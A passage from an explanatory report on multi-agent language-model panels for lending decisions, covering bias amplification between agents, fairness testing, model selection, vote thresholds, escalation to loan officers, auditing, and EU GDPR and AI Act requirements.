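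The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds, almost always until they all agreed. In one version they joined a shared discussion from the start. In the other, each agent wrote a draft alone and then revised it after reading the others' drafts.

Madigan and colleagues single out three of the income panels. The figures below are differences in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

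| Members | Each member alone | Shared discussion | Drafts, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first panel had a wider gap than any of its members, and the second had a narrower one. The third matched its best member in the shared discussion and came close to it in the other version. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a panel's disparity from its members' disparities.

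These three examples are not strong evidence for that conclusion. In a sample of 488 people, half a dozen changed answers can move the accuracy gap by more than 2 points. The gap also reflects factors other than unfair treatment. A much smaller share of women than men in this data set earns over $50,000, so a model that answers "no" too readily will be right more often about women.

Across all the panels, discussion usually narrowed the gaps a little. Compared with a member working alone, the median change was a 3% reduction in the accuracy gap on the income data and an 8% reduction on the credit data. The equalised-odds gap fell by about 28% on both. The gap in true-positive rates, meaning how often the system recognised people with high incomes or high credit risk, fell most, by 80%. Only the gap in precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, typically grew, by 6% on the income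 data and 10% on the credit data.

In rare cases the gaps grew much more, by up to a factor of ten, though the size of the increase depends on what the panel is compared with. On the income data, Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 2.3 points, GPT-4.1 15.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 27.7. After the shared discussion, the panel of all three had a gap of 25.6. That is eleven times the gap of its best member, 1.7 times the members' average, and slightly less than the gap of its worst member. The same panel is third in the table above, as an example of discussion reducing a disparity, so a lender that chose its measure after seeing the results could present the panel as a success or a failure.

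The measures also record only the size of a gap, so they would show no change if a discussion turned a 5-point advantage for men into a 5-point advantage for women.

The study doesn't test independent voting, because the agents read one another's answers and nearly always reached full agreement. Madigan and colleagues report results only after discussion, so it is unknown whether a vote on the agents' first answers would have been fairer. The panel that Morla and colleagues simulated within one request doesn't settle this question either, because one model wrote all the parts. That panel showed no consistent increase in disparity over a direct decision.

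### When one agent's bias reaches the others

Once agents read one another's work, a bias in one member can change how the others vote. The bias would matter little if the others simply outvoted that member.

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested panels of four agents that scored résumés on a five-point scale. Each agent focused on a different quality, such as experience, and read the others' assessments between rounds. The résumés came in 8,000 versions suggesting different genders and ethnicities. When one agent had a stereotyped bias for two rounds, the other agents' scores moved in the same direction and stayed shifted after the first agent's bias ended.

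This may be partly because the agents settled quickly. Even in panels with no introduced bias, the average score typically changed less than a fifth as much between the last rounds as between the first. By the time the biased agent returned to normal, the agents were revising their scores little. Using models from different families did not prevent the bias from spreading.

Ganesh and colleagues saw a related effect in panels that reviewed 1,950 conference papers, where nobody had introduced a bias. Average scores for different research fields moved further apart with each round, and the same fields did badly whichever model the panel used. Weaker papers may explain why some fields scored lower, but they wouldn't explain why discussion kept widening the differences.

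*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) also found that answers became more one-sided as they passed along a chain of agents. Four agents took turns dividing a probability among three people competing for something like a visa or an organ transplant, and each agent read the reasoning of those before it. The first agent might start close to an even split, but later agents would treat its weak preference as a reason to favor the same person more strongly. Giving the agents different professions or roles did not stop this, although an agent assigned to question the earlier analysis sometimes reduced it for a while.

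Mixing two models produced less one-sidedness than using the worse model alone, but more than using the better one alone. Li and colleagues measured one-sidedness relative to the first agent's answer. After four rounds of a more densely linked arrangement, it had doubled in panels of GPT-4o-mini, risen by 20% in panels of DeepSeek-R1, and risen by 44% in panels that used both.

A panel can be very one-sided without creating a disparity between groups, for example by confidently choosing a man in half the scenarios and a woman in the other half. In one test with DeepSeek-V3, the final choices leaned towards younger people, women and Black people. However, the prompt told the agents to consider age, race and gender, which a lender's prompt would never do, and the three candidates differed in all of these at once.

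In another of their examples, which is closer to a real risk, the material for a visa decision included a sentence saying that young people are often behind innovative achievements. The first Gemini 3.1 Pro agent strongly favoured the youngest candidate, and later agents strengthened that preference. Without the sentence, the panel's answer was balanced. This is a single case, but it shows how a remark in a document could bias every agent on a panel in the same direction.

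Agents with the same leaning can also remove one another's safeguards. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied predictions of whether school students would pass a course. One agent summarised patterns in the data and another made a prediction. An ordinary statistical model made a separate prediction, and a language-model judge decided cases where the two predictions differed.

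The shifts reported here are the favoured sex's gain plus the other sex's loss. With Gemini 3 in all three agent roles, a bias in only one role moved outcomes towards the favoured sex by 7.7, 10.3 or 0.8 points, depending on the role, which adds up to 18.8. When all three roles had the same bias, outcomes moved by 36.6 points. It makes sense that the combined shift was larger than the sum, because a biased judge has little influence if few cases reach it, and an impartial judge can correct a biased prediction. When the prediction and the judge are both biased, more cases reach a judge that will decide them in the same direction.

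Wu and colleagues describe it as a general pattern that the combined shift is larger than the sum of the separate ones, but their results show this for only two of the five models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4. The combined shift was smaller than the sum for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus. GPT-5.4 also stayed close to zero in most conditions. A shared leaning can therefore do more damage than the separate shifts suggest, but the choice of model made a larger difference.

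The statistical model was a useful check when only one agent was biased. In panels that included it and a judge, bias in the prediction agent moved outcomes 74% less on average than in panels without them, at least when the bias favoured girls. With Gemini 3, the statistical model helped much less when all the agents shared the bias. A lender's statistical model would also learn from past loans, so it could add its own bias.

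### Chains, hubs and open discussion

Whether more contact between agents spreads a bias or dilutes it is less clear, because two studies reached opposite results.

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), agents answered questions that invite a stereotype but have "unknown" as the right answer. Discussion increased the number of stereotyped answers in most settings, and they spread mostly in the first round. The effect depended heavily on how the agents behaved towards one another. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 mini avoided stereotypes in 93.1% of cases both when working alone and when the agents cooperated, but in only 86.5% when they competed. When the agents represented rival social groups and competed, the figure fell to 26.7%.

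Nguyen and colleagues counted a discussion as free of stereotypes only if every agent's final answer was free of them. Four agents are more likely than one to produce at least one stereotyped answer, so some of the decline may come from this counting rule. Their comparison of layouts isn't affected by this problem, because it always used five agents. Llama 3.1 70B panels avoided stereotypes in 70.7% of cases when every agent read all the others and in 83.9% when the agents formed a chain. GPT-4o-mini showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

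*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) found that chains were the layout most vulnerable to bias. The researchers used five copies of one model to predict incomes, reoffending and hospital readmissions, and measured how decisions changed when a bias entered at a particular point. With Qwen3-8B, the gap between men's and women's true-positive rates grew by up to 70 percentage points in a chain and 61 in a loop. In panels where every agent read all the others, the largest increase was 25 points, which required bias in four of the five agents.

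The biased agent's position also mattered. In a star, where one central agent exchanges answers with the rest and makes the final decision, a bias in the central agent affected far more decisions than a bias in one, two or three of the outer agents. In a chain, a bias near the end generally did more harm than one at the start, because fewer agents came after it.

The two studies' results probably differ because they tested different threats. In the question sets, any agent could produce a stereotype by itself, and every extra link passed it to another agent. In the prediction tasks, the bias came from outside, and the agents in a well-connected panel could compare it with several unaffected answers. The decision rules differed too. Chataigner and colleagues took a majority vote in the well-connected panels but let a single agent decide in the chain, the loop and the star. Some of the protection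 they attribute to the layout may therefore come from the vote.

Voting did absorb some of the damage. In one arrangement where each agent read three others, a bias in four agents changed 10% of individual decisions but only 5% of the panel's. A lender mainly worried about one faulty or manipulated agent has some reason to prefer a well-connected panel with a final vote to a chain. More discussion is unlikely to help with a bias that all the lender's models share.

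Models also reacted differently to the same bias. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt it, while the larger of two Gemma 4 models often moved away from it in chains and loops. The smaller Gemma changed its answers in no particular direction. In a chain, up to 20% of its panel's final decisions changed while the gap between men and women barely moved, because the changes largely offset one another. A test should count changed decisions as well as gaps, because an applicant's approval can become a refusal even when the gap stays about the same.

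### Testing the whole panel

A lender has to test the panel as it will run, with its real prompts, documents and decision rule, because neither the members' separate results nor the panel's layout reliably predicts the outcome. A simplified test can miss bias, since the models Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair until the prompts became realistic.

The lender could take 1,000 past applications and submit each one twice, once with a name from each group. The two versions must go in as separate requests, so that nothing in an agent's input reveals the comparison. Using many names for each group reduces the risk of measuring a reaction to one name. The lender should also resubmit some applications unchanged to measure how often the panel's decisions flip anyway.

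Suppose the two versions get different decisions in 60 of the 1,000 pairs. If names have no effect, each of these 60 is equally likely to favour either group. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so a 40 to 20 split, which is a gap of 2 percentage points, would be good evidence of a disparity. A split at least as uneven as 33 to 27 would happen by chance about half the time, so a 33 to 27 split would not be evidence of one.

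A small test that finds no gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness. If 6% of pairs differ, a test with 1,000 files will usually detect a gap of about 2 points. A test with 100 files would produce only about six differing pairs. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so all six would have to favour the same group to be good evidence of a gap.

For more than two groups, the lender can use the shuffling test that Morla and colleagues describe:

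1. Calculate the panel's average score or approval rate for each group, and the difference between the highest and the lowest.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random within each file's set of results, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

If shuffling the name labels produces a gap between group averages at least as large as the real one in fewer than, say, 5% of shuffles, names probably matter. The averages must be taken across files. Shuffling labels cannot change the highest and lowest scores within a single file, so a test based on those scores would never detect an effect.

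The lender should record the result at each stage: every agent's first vote, the majority of those votes, the votes after any discussion, the final decision and the cases that went to a loan officer. If the gap between groups is 1 point in the first votes and 5 points after discussion, the lender knows that most of it arose during the discussion. If all the agents lean the same way from the start, changing the discussion won't fix that. Counting escalations by group would also show whether one group waits for a human more often, which may not be visible in approval rates.

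A second round should keep the name fixed and change something else that can signal a group, such as the neighbourhood, a college or a club. The models' written reasons often leave out what influenced the decision, so they cannot replace this round. The round requires judgement, because an address can also be legitimately relevant to a property's value.

Changing names cannot show whether the panel makes more mistakes about one group's real applications. For that, the lender needs past files with reliable outcomes to test for equalised odds between actual men and women. Loan records make this difficult because the lender knows whether approved applicants repaid but not whether refused ones would have. Experienced loan officers could judge a sample of refused files again without seeing names, although their judgements may also be biased.

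The lender should run the tests again whenever it changes a model, a prompt or the order in which agents read one another's work. It also needs to choose its measures and the largest gap it will accept before testing. Otherwise it can report whichever measure happened to improve, as was possible with the Grok 4 panel.

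## Choosing the panel and turning its votes into a decision

Before testing a panel, a lender has to choose the agents, how many of them must approve a loan, and which files a loan officer will read. The obvious way to choose the agents is to rank the available models by accuracy and take the top three.

### Why the top three may not be the best three

Suppose the three most accurate models are each right on 80% of files and always make the same mistakes, so their majority vote is also right on 80%. If the lender replaces two of them with models that are right on only 70% of files but err independently, the majority vote is right on 82.6%. The second panel is better even though its members are on average almost 7 percentage points less accurate.

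Turkmen and colleagues prove that the most accurate models make the best panel when their errors are independent, so shared errors are the only reason to choose differently. In their test on medical exam questions, ranking 12 models by accuracy put four OpenAI models on the panel. The five most accurate models together had an error rate of 17.0%.

### Selecting models by what they add

Turkmen and colleagues choose models by mutual information, which measures how much the agents' answers reduce the uncertainty about the correct one. If "approve" and "refuse" are equally likely to be correct, the uncertainty is one bit. An agent with 80% accuracy removes 0.28 bits, and adding an exact copy of that agent removes no more. Adding an independent agent with 70% accuracy raises the total removed to 0.35 bits. The weaker agent can't outvote the stronger one, but the stronger one is right 90% of the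 time when the two agree and 63% of the time when they disagree.

The selection takes four steps:

1. Collect every candidate model's answers on cases with known correct answers.
2. Choose the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct one.
3. Calculate how much each remaining model would add to the models already chosen, and take the one that adds most.
4. Repeat until the panel is as large as the budget allows.

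If the pattern of errors is the same whichever answer is correct, the gain from adding model j to a panel S is

$$\Delta(j\mid S)=I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S)$$

Here I is mutual information, Y is the correct answer, X stands for the models' answers and E for their errors. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises a model for repeating answers the panel already has. For the exact copy, the three terms are 0.28, 1 and 0.72, so the gain is zero.

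The last term raises a model's score when its errors are related to the panel's. This offsets the penalty for repetition, which alone would be too large for accurate models because they agree mostly by being right. A common selection rule leaves this term out. On the medical questions, that rule chose GPT-4.1 nano, which ranked 11th of 12 for accuracy, as its third model, and the panel's error rate stalled at around 17.3%. The full method chose Qwen3-235B at a similar stage and reached an error rate of 16.3% with five models from four developers.

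That is only 0.7 points better than the five most accurate models. The gain was similar on general-knowledge questions and smaller on film reviews, where the models' errors were much more alike.

The method also needs a lot of verified cases. Turkmen and colleagues decide each case by looking up which verdict was usually right when the models gave the same combination of answers. Five models can give 32 combinations of yes and no, but 13 models can give 8,192, and many of those rarely or never appear in the data. On the general-knowledge questions, the error rate rose from 14% with six models to about 17% with all 13, even though the researchers had about 8,000 labelled items. A lender with 500 verified files should probably keep the panel small and count votes instead.

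Choosing one model from each vendor is a shortcut, but the evidence for it is mixed. Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between OpenAI models on the medical questions and 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different families. Li and Hai found lower average correlations within families (0.48) than between them (0.60) on cases that called for refusal, and no detectable difference after adjusting for ability. Li and Hai's same-family pairs included models of very different sizes, which may explain the conflict. A lender that has verified files should measure the correlation on those files.

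### Choosing without an answer key

A lender with no verified files could compare how the models write. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, from September 2026, tests this idea on 38 models that answered 100 open-ended prompts. The researchers ran pairs of responses through file-compression software. Two responses share structure if they compress much better together than separately. The researchers then shuffled each response to estimate the effect of its length and mix of characters, and removed that effect. The remainder measures how differently two models construct a text, rather than how much the meaning differs.

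Models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated sets of questions. After allowing for ability and differences in meaning, the average correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The correlation was modest but negative on all ten sets.

The evidence about whole panels is less certain. The researchers scored all 501,942 possible panels of five and compared the 200 most diverse with equally capable panels. They first measured how often members gave the same wrong answer to questions that every member got wrong, corrected for chance. The diverse panels scored 0.040 lower, with an interval from 0.092 lower to 0.011 higher. When the comparison panels were also similar in the meaning of their responses, the difference was 0.017, with an interval from 0.039 lower to 0.004 higher. Both intervals include zero, so diversity may have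 had no effect on this measure.

The result for majority voting is clearer and matters more to a lender. The diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels, and the interval for this difference excludes zero. Correct answers rose slightly, from 71.6 to 72.4. When at least four of the five members had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. A lender that used a diverse panel with this rule would therefore mainly send more files to its loan officers.

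### One model with different inputs

Agents can also differ in the input they receive. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, three classifiers all used Gemini 2.5 Flash to tell officials from members of the public at city-council meetings. One compared the speaker's voice clip with labelled clips from a fixed collection. Another compared it with the voices of people who spoke at around the same time in the meeting, using labels from an earlier pass. The third used audio of the speaker together with the people who spoke immediately before and after.

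Individually, the three classifiers were right on 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of speakers, and their majority vote was right on 87.7%. The vote's one-point lead over the best classifier could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but its leads over the other two were statistically significant. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question three times, taking the majority answer hardly reduced the cost of mistakes.

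A lender could give one agent the bank statements, another the payslips and application form, and a third the whole file with a checklist of lending rules. But an agent that doesn't see the bank statements can't find Claire Hughes's car payment, so the lender would need to test whether the agents' greater independence makes up for the missing information.

### How many approvals to require

A simple majority is only one way to count the votes. Suppose three independent reviewers each approve a good application with probability 0.80 and a bad one with probability 0.25. The lender could require one approval, two or all three.

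If one approval is enough, the lender refuses a good application only when all three reviewers do, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But it also approves a bad application unless all three refuse it, so 57.8% of bad applications get through. If all three must approve, only 1.6% of bad applications get through, but the lender refuses 48.8% of good ones.

The table shows how each rule performs on 100 good and 100 bad applications. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors when a false acceptance counts 0.2, 1 or 5 times as much as a false rejection.

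| Approvals required | Good refused | Bad approved | Cost at 0.2 | Cost at 1 | Cost at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 | 57.8 | **12.4** | 58.6 | 289.9 |
| Two | 10.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 | **26.0** | 88.5 |
| Three | 48.8 | 1.6 | 49.1 | 50.4 | **56.6** |

For these reviewers, requiring one approval is best when a false acceptance is less than about 0.23 times as harmful as a false rejection, and requiring three is best when it is more than about 2.7 times as harmful.

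The mix of applications matters as much as the costs. Li and Hai combine the two in a single number:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{share of bad cases}}{\text{share of good cases}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false acceptance}}{\text{cost of a false rejection}}$$

When good and bad applications are equally common, κ equals the cost ratio, as in the table. If only one application in ten is bad, a cost ratio of 5 gives a κ of 0.56, and requiring two approvals becomes the rule with the lowest cost.

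Correlated errors make every rule behave more like a single reviewer. With an error correlation of 0.5 in the beta-binomial model, each column's lowest-cost rule stays the same, but the lowest costs rise from 12.4, 26.0 and 56.6 to 16.8, 41.8 and 91.4. Requiring all three approvals lets through 11.7% of bad applications, about seven times as many as before.

### Setting the threshold from real votes

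Li and Hai (July 2026) tested these rules on 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Li and Hai estimated approval rates and correlations from half the items, used them to choose a threshold, and measured the loss from mistakes on the other half.

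Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, compared with an average of about 0.6 between open models from different families. Eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were more correlated with each other than the open models were. On cases they should have rejected, their correlation was 0.90 for factual claims and 0.78 for misconceptions, although only a few pairs could be measured. Letting models reason before they voted seemed to lower the correlation among the open models but had no clear effect among the commercial ones.

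Thresholds that accounted for both costs and correlations between votes reduced the cost of mistakes by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About 82% of that saving came from setting the threshold by cost while treating the votes as independent, and the rest came from modelling the correlations. This is useful for lenders, who can estimate costs and approval rates more easily than correlations.

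The 15.7% is an average over values of κ from 0.25 to 4. A lender with a κ near 1 can expect a smaller saving, since a majority vote is often close to the best rule there. The saving was about 20% for panels that included several models, but 2% for panels made of one model's repeated answers.

### Giving some votes more weight

Equal votes waste information when one agent is much better than the others. If errors are independent, the best weight for an agent with accuracy p is ln(p/(1−p)). An agent with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and two agents with 70% accuracy get 0.85 each. The two weaker agents together have less weight than the strong one, so the panel always follows the strong one and is right on 90% of files, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary majority vote. If the best agent has 80% accuracy, its weight is 1.39, so the two weaker agents can outvote it and the weighted vote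 gives the same decisions as a majority vote.

The formula gives two near-identical agents twice the influence they should have. More complex rules can correct for this, but they need more data, and Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of combining the nine judges' votes helped little.

Another option is to have a stronger model set the weights for each case. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared this with plain averaging. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, which can mean screening thousands of titles and abstracts. Three small models from 2024 scored 66,622 abstracts from 28 medical reviews against each review's inclusion criteria. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then either graded their answers, so that the grades could serve as weights, or gave its own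 verdict.

The table shows how much reading each method could save, compared with reading in random order, while still finding 95% of the relevant studies.

| Method | Reviews of diagnostic tests | Reviews of treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 53% | 48% |
| Average of the three models | 68% | 61% |
| Average after a debate | 58% | 59% |
| Average weighted by the larger model | 59% | 53% |
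| Larger model decides | 55% | 52% |

Plain averaging saved the most reading in both groups. It cost $44 for the diagnostic reviews, compared with $653 for the larger model's grading. Averaging worked less well after debate, probably because debate made the models' scores more alike. The reading savings are theoretical, because a team that hasn't read all the abstracts doesn't know when it has found 95% of the relevant ones.

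### Writing one answer from several

A panel that has to give reasons needs more than a vote count. One solution is to have a model read all the agents' answers and combine them into one. The first version of *Council Mode* (Wu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) made large claims for this approach. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered separately, and a fourth model wrote up what they agreed on, where they conflicted and what only one of them had found.

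That version reports a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 16.7% for the best single model, Claude. The rate was 14.2% when a majority vote replaced the written synthesis. The paper also claims to reduce "bias variance" by 85% to 89%. Bias variance here means how much scores vary between subjects such as law and medicine, so the reduction doesn't show whether the council treats men and women alike.

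The September version reports a much smaller advantage on a different test of 100 research tasks, with another model grading the answers against detailed criteria. After the three members answered, the council now used one step to analyse their answers and another to write the final text. It scored 70.98 out of 100, and its best member, Claude, scored 70.52. The lead was 0.47 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61. The council did better than Claude on 49 tasks, worse on 49 and equally well on two. Across all its steps, it generated almost three times as much text as Claude alone.

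These scores don't measure hallucination, so they don't directly contradict the April result. But the September comparison gives little reason to expect a council to beat its best member, and a lender shouldn't plan around the earlier figures.

It is also unclear whether the separate analysis step helped. The council scored 1.87 points higher than a simpler method in which one model merged the answers directly. But on the 68 tasks where the reported version of the merging model was the same for both methods, the simpler method scored 1.69 points higher. Wu and colleagues chose this subset after seeing the results, so the second comparison casts doubt on the analysis step's benefit but does not show that the simpler method is better.

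The synthesis often lost points that only one member had made. The council's final answer met 99% of the grading criteria that all three members had met, but 51% of those that only one had met. The car payment in the Hughes file is this kind of point, since only one of the three agents noticed it. A lender that uses a written synthesis should attach every agent's objections to it, so a loan officer can see what the final text left out.

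Some results for written synthesis are more favourable, but they come from an easier comparison. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) tested councils of four models, in which the members assessed one another's anonymous answers and a chair wrote the final one. The councils did better than the pooled results of individual models, but those included weaker models, while the chair was the highest-ranked model in its group. A lender would want to know whether the council beats its chair working alone.

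### Which cases go to a person

The simplest escalation rule accepts unanimous verdicts and sends every split vote to a loan officer. Suppose the same three reviewers vote on 1,000 applications, of which 600 are good.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Split votes sent to an officer | 513 | 257 |
| Bad applications that all three approve | 6 | 47 |
| Good applications that all three refuse | 5 | 53 |

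The correlated panel sends half as many files to the officers but lets through nine times as many mistakes. A lender that looks only at the votes sees the shorter queue but not the extra mistakes, so it might well conclude that this panel is better.

An officer should review a file when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the cost of the review. Suppose a bad loan loses $5,000 and a review costs $150. If the agents' errors are independent, 2.0% of unanimously approved applications are bad, so the expected loss on each is about $100, which is less than the cost of a review. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 10.4% are bad and the expected loss is $521. The lender should then have an officer read every unanimous approval too, assuming the officer would catch most of the bad ones.

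Some files should go to an officer regardless of how the agents vote. If one reviewer reports that a document is missing, the file should go to an officer even if two other agents approve it, because approvals from agents that did not look for the document don't show that it is there. Unusually large loans should also go to an officer, because the expected loss grows with the size of the loan.

### Auditing the cases that nobody reads

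Unanimous mistakes never reach an officer under this rule, so the lender has to look for them. It can take a random sample of the agreed cases and have experienced officers decide them from the file, without seeing the panel's verdict. The sample must be random because officers who pick suspicious-looking files will miss errors that look ordinary, and their results won't give an error rate for the rest.

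Suppose the officers audit 300 unanimous approvals and find six that the lender should have refused. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At $5,000 per bad loan, the expected loss is between $35 and $215 per approval, so the officers can't tell whether a $150 review is worthwhile. Even if they had found no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%.

At $150 each, 300 reviews cost $45,000, which is too much for a panel that handles a few hundred files a year but reasonable for one that handles 50,000. The lender should sample refusals separately, because auditing approvals cannot reveal good applicants whom the panel turned away.

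### How review teams divide the work

Systematic-review teams have already tried many of these rules. A relevant study that screening excludes is usually lost for good, whereas an irrelevant one that gets through only takes time to read later. False rejections are therefore the more serious error, which favours a rule that keeps a study if any panel member votes to include it.

In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti and colleagues describe two opposite rules for combining a model's vote with a person's. Either can include a study when they work "in parallel", so the team misses fewer relevant studies. Working "in series" requires both to agree, which leaves fewer irrelevant studies in the review. They warn that a model working as the only first screener would need to find every relevant study. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine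 Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two Llama models found 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies in a test sample. The review team judged that neither model could exclude studies on its own, and people settled the disagreements and uncertain cases.

*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes a procedure that a lender could copy. Several people first screen 10% to 20% of the abstracts independently and resolve their disagreements. The team compares the models' decisions with theirs and can stop if the results are poor. Otherwise, three models screen the remaining abstracts. A unanimous decision stands, and a person decides the other cases.

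Suppose a team has 5,000 abstracts. People screen 750 as the benchmark, and the models disagree on a fifth (850) of the other 4,250. If people read those too, they read 1,600 abstracts in total, which saves 68% of the reading. Leaving out the benchmark would raise the reported saving to 80%. *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses an estimate by Sciurti and colleagues that a majority vote of three small models reduces the workload by 79% to 91%. Any such figure depends on which human work it counts.

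A benchmark of this size also provides little information about how many relevant studies the models miss. In the 28 reviews that Akinseloyin and colleagues used, an average of 5.8% of abstracts were relevant. At that rate, 750 abstracts would contain about 44 relevant ones. Even if the models found all 44, they could still be missing more than 6% of relevant studies in the full set. A lender has the same problem if bad applications are rare, and can reduce it by adding known bad files from earlier years to its test.

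### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

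There are three exceptions. A lender may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

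The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. The duties already apply unless the postponement has become law, so a lender needs to check the current text of the Act.

Adding more models does not count as human review under either law, because Article 22 refers to human intervention and Article 14 to "natural persons". A loan officer who confirms every recommendation without reading the file probably doesn't count either. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough.

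Escalating split votes doesn't solve this for applicants on whom the agents agree. If all three agents vote to refuse Claire Hughes and no officer reads her file, the refusal is still solely automated, and the lender needs one of the three exceptions. Putting an officer's name on the refusal may not help, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score.
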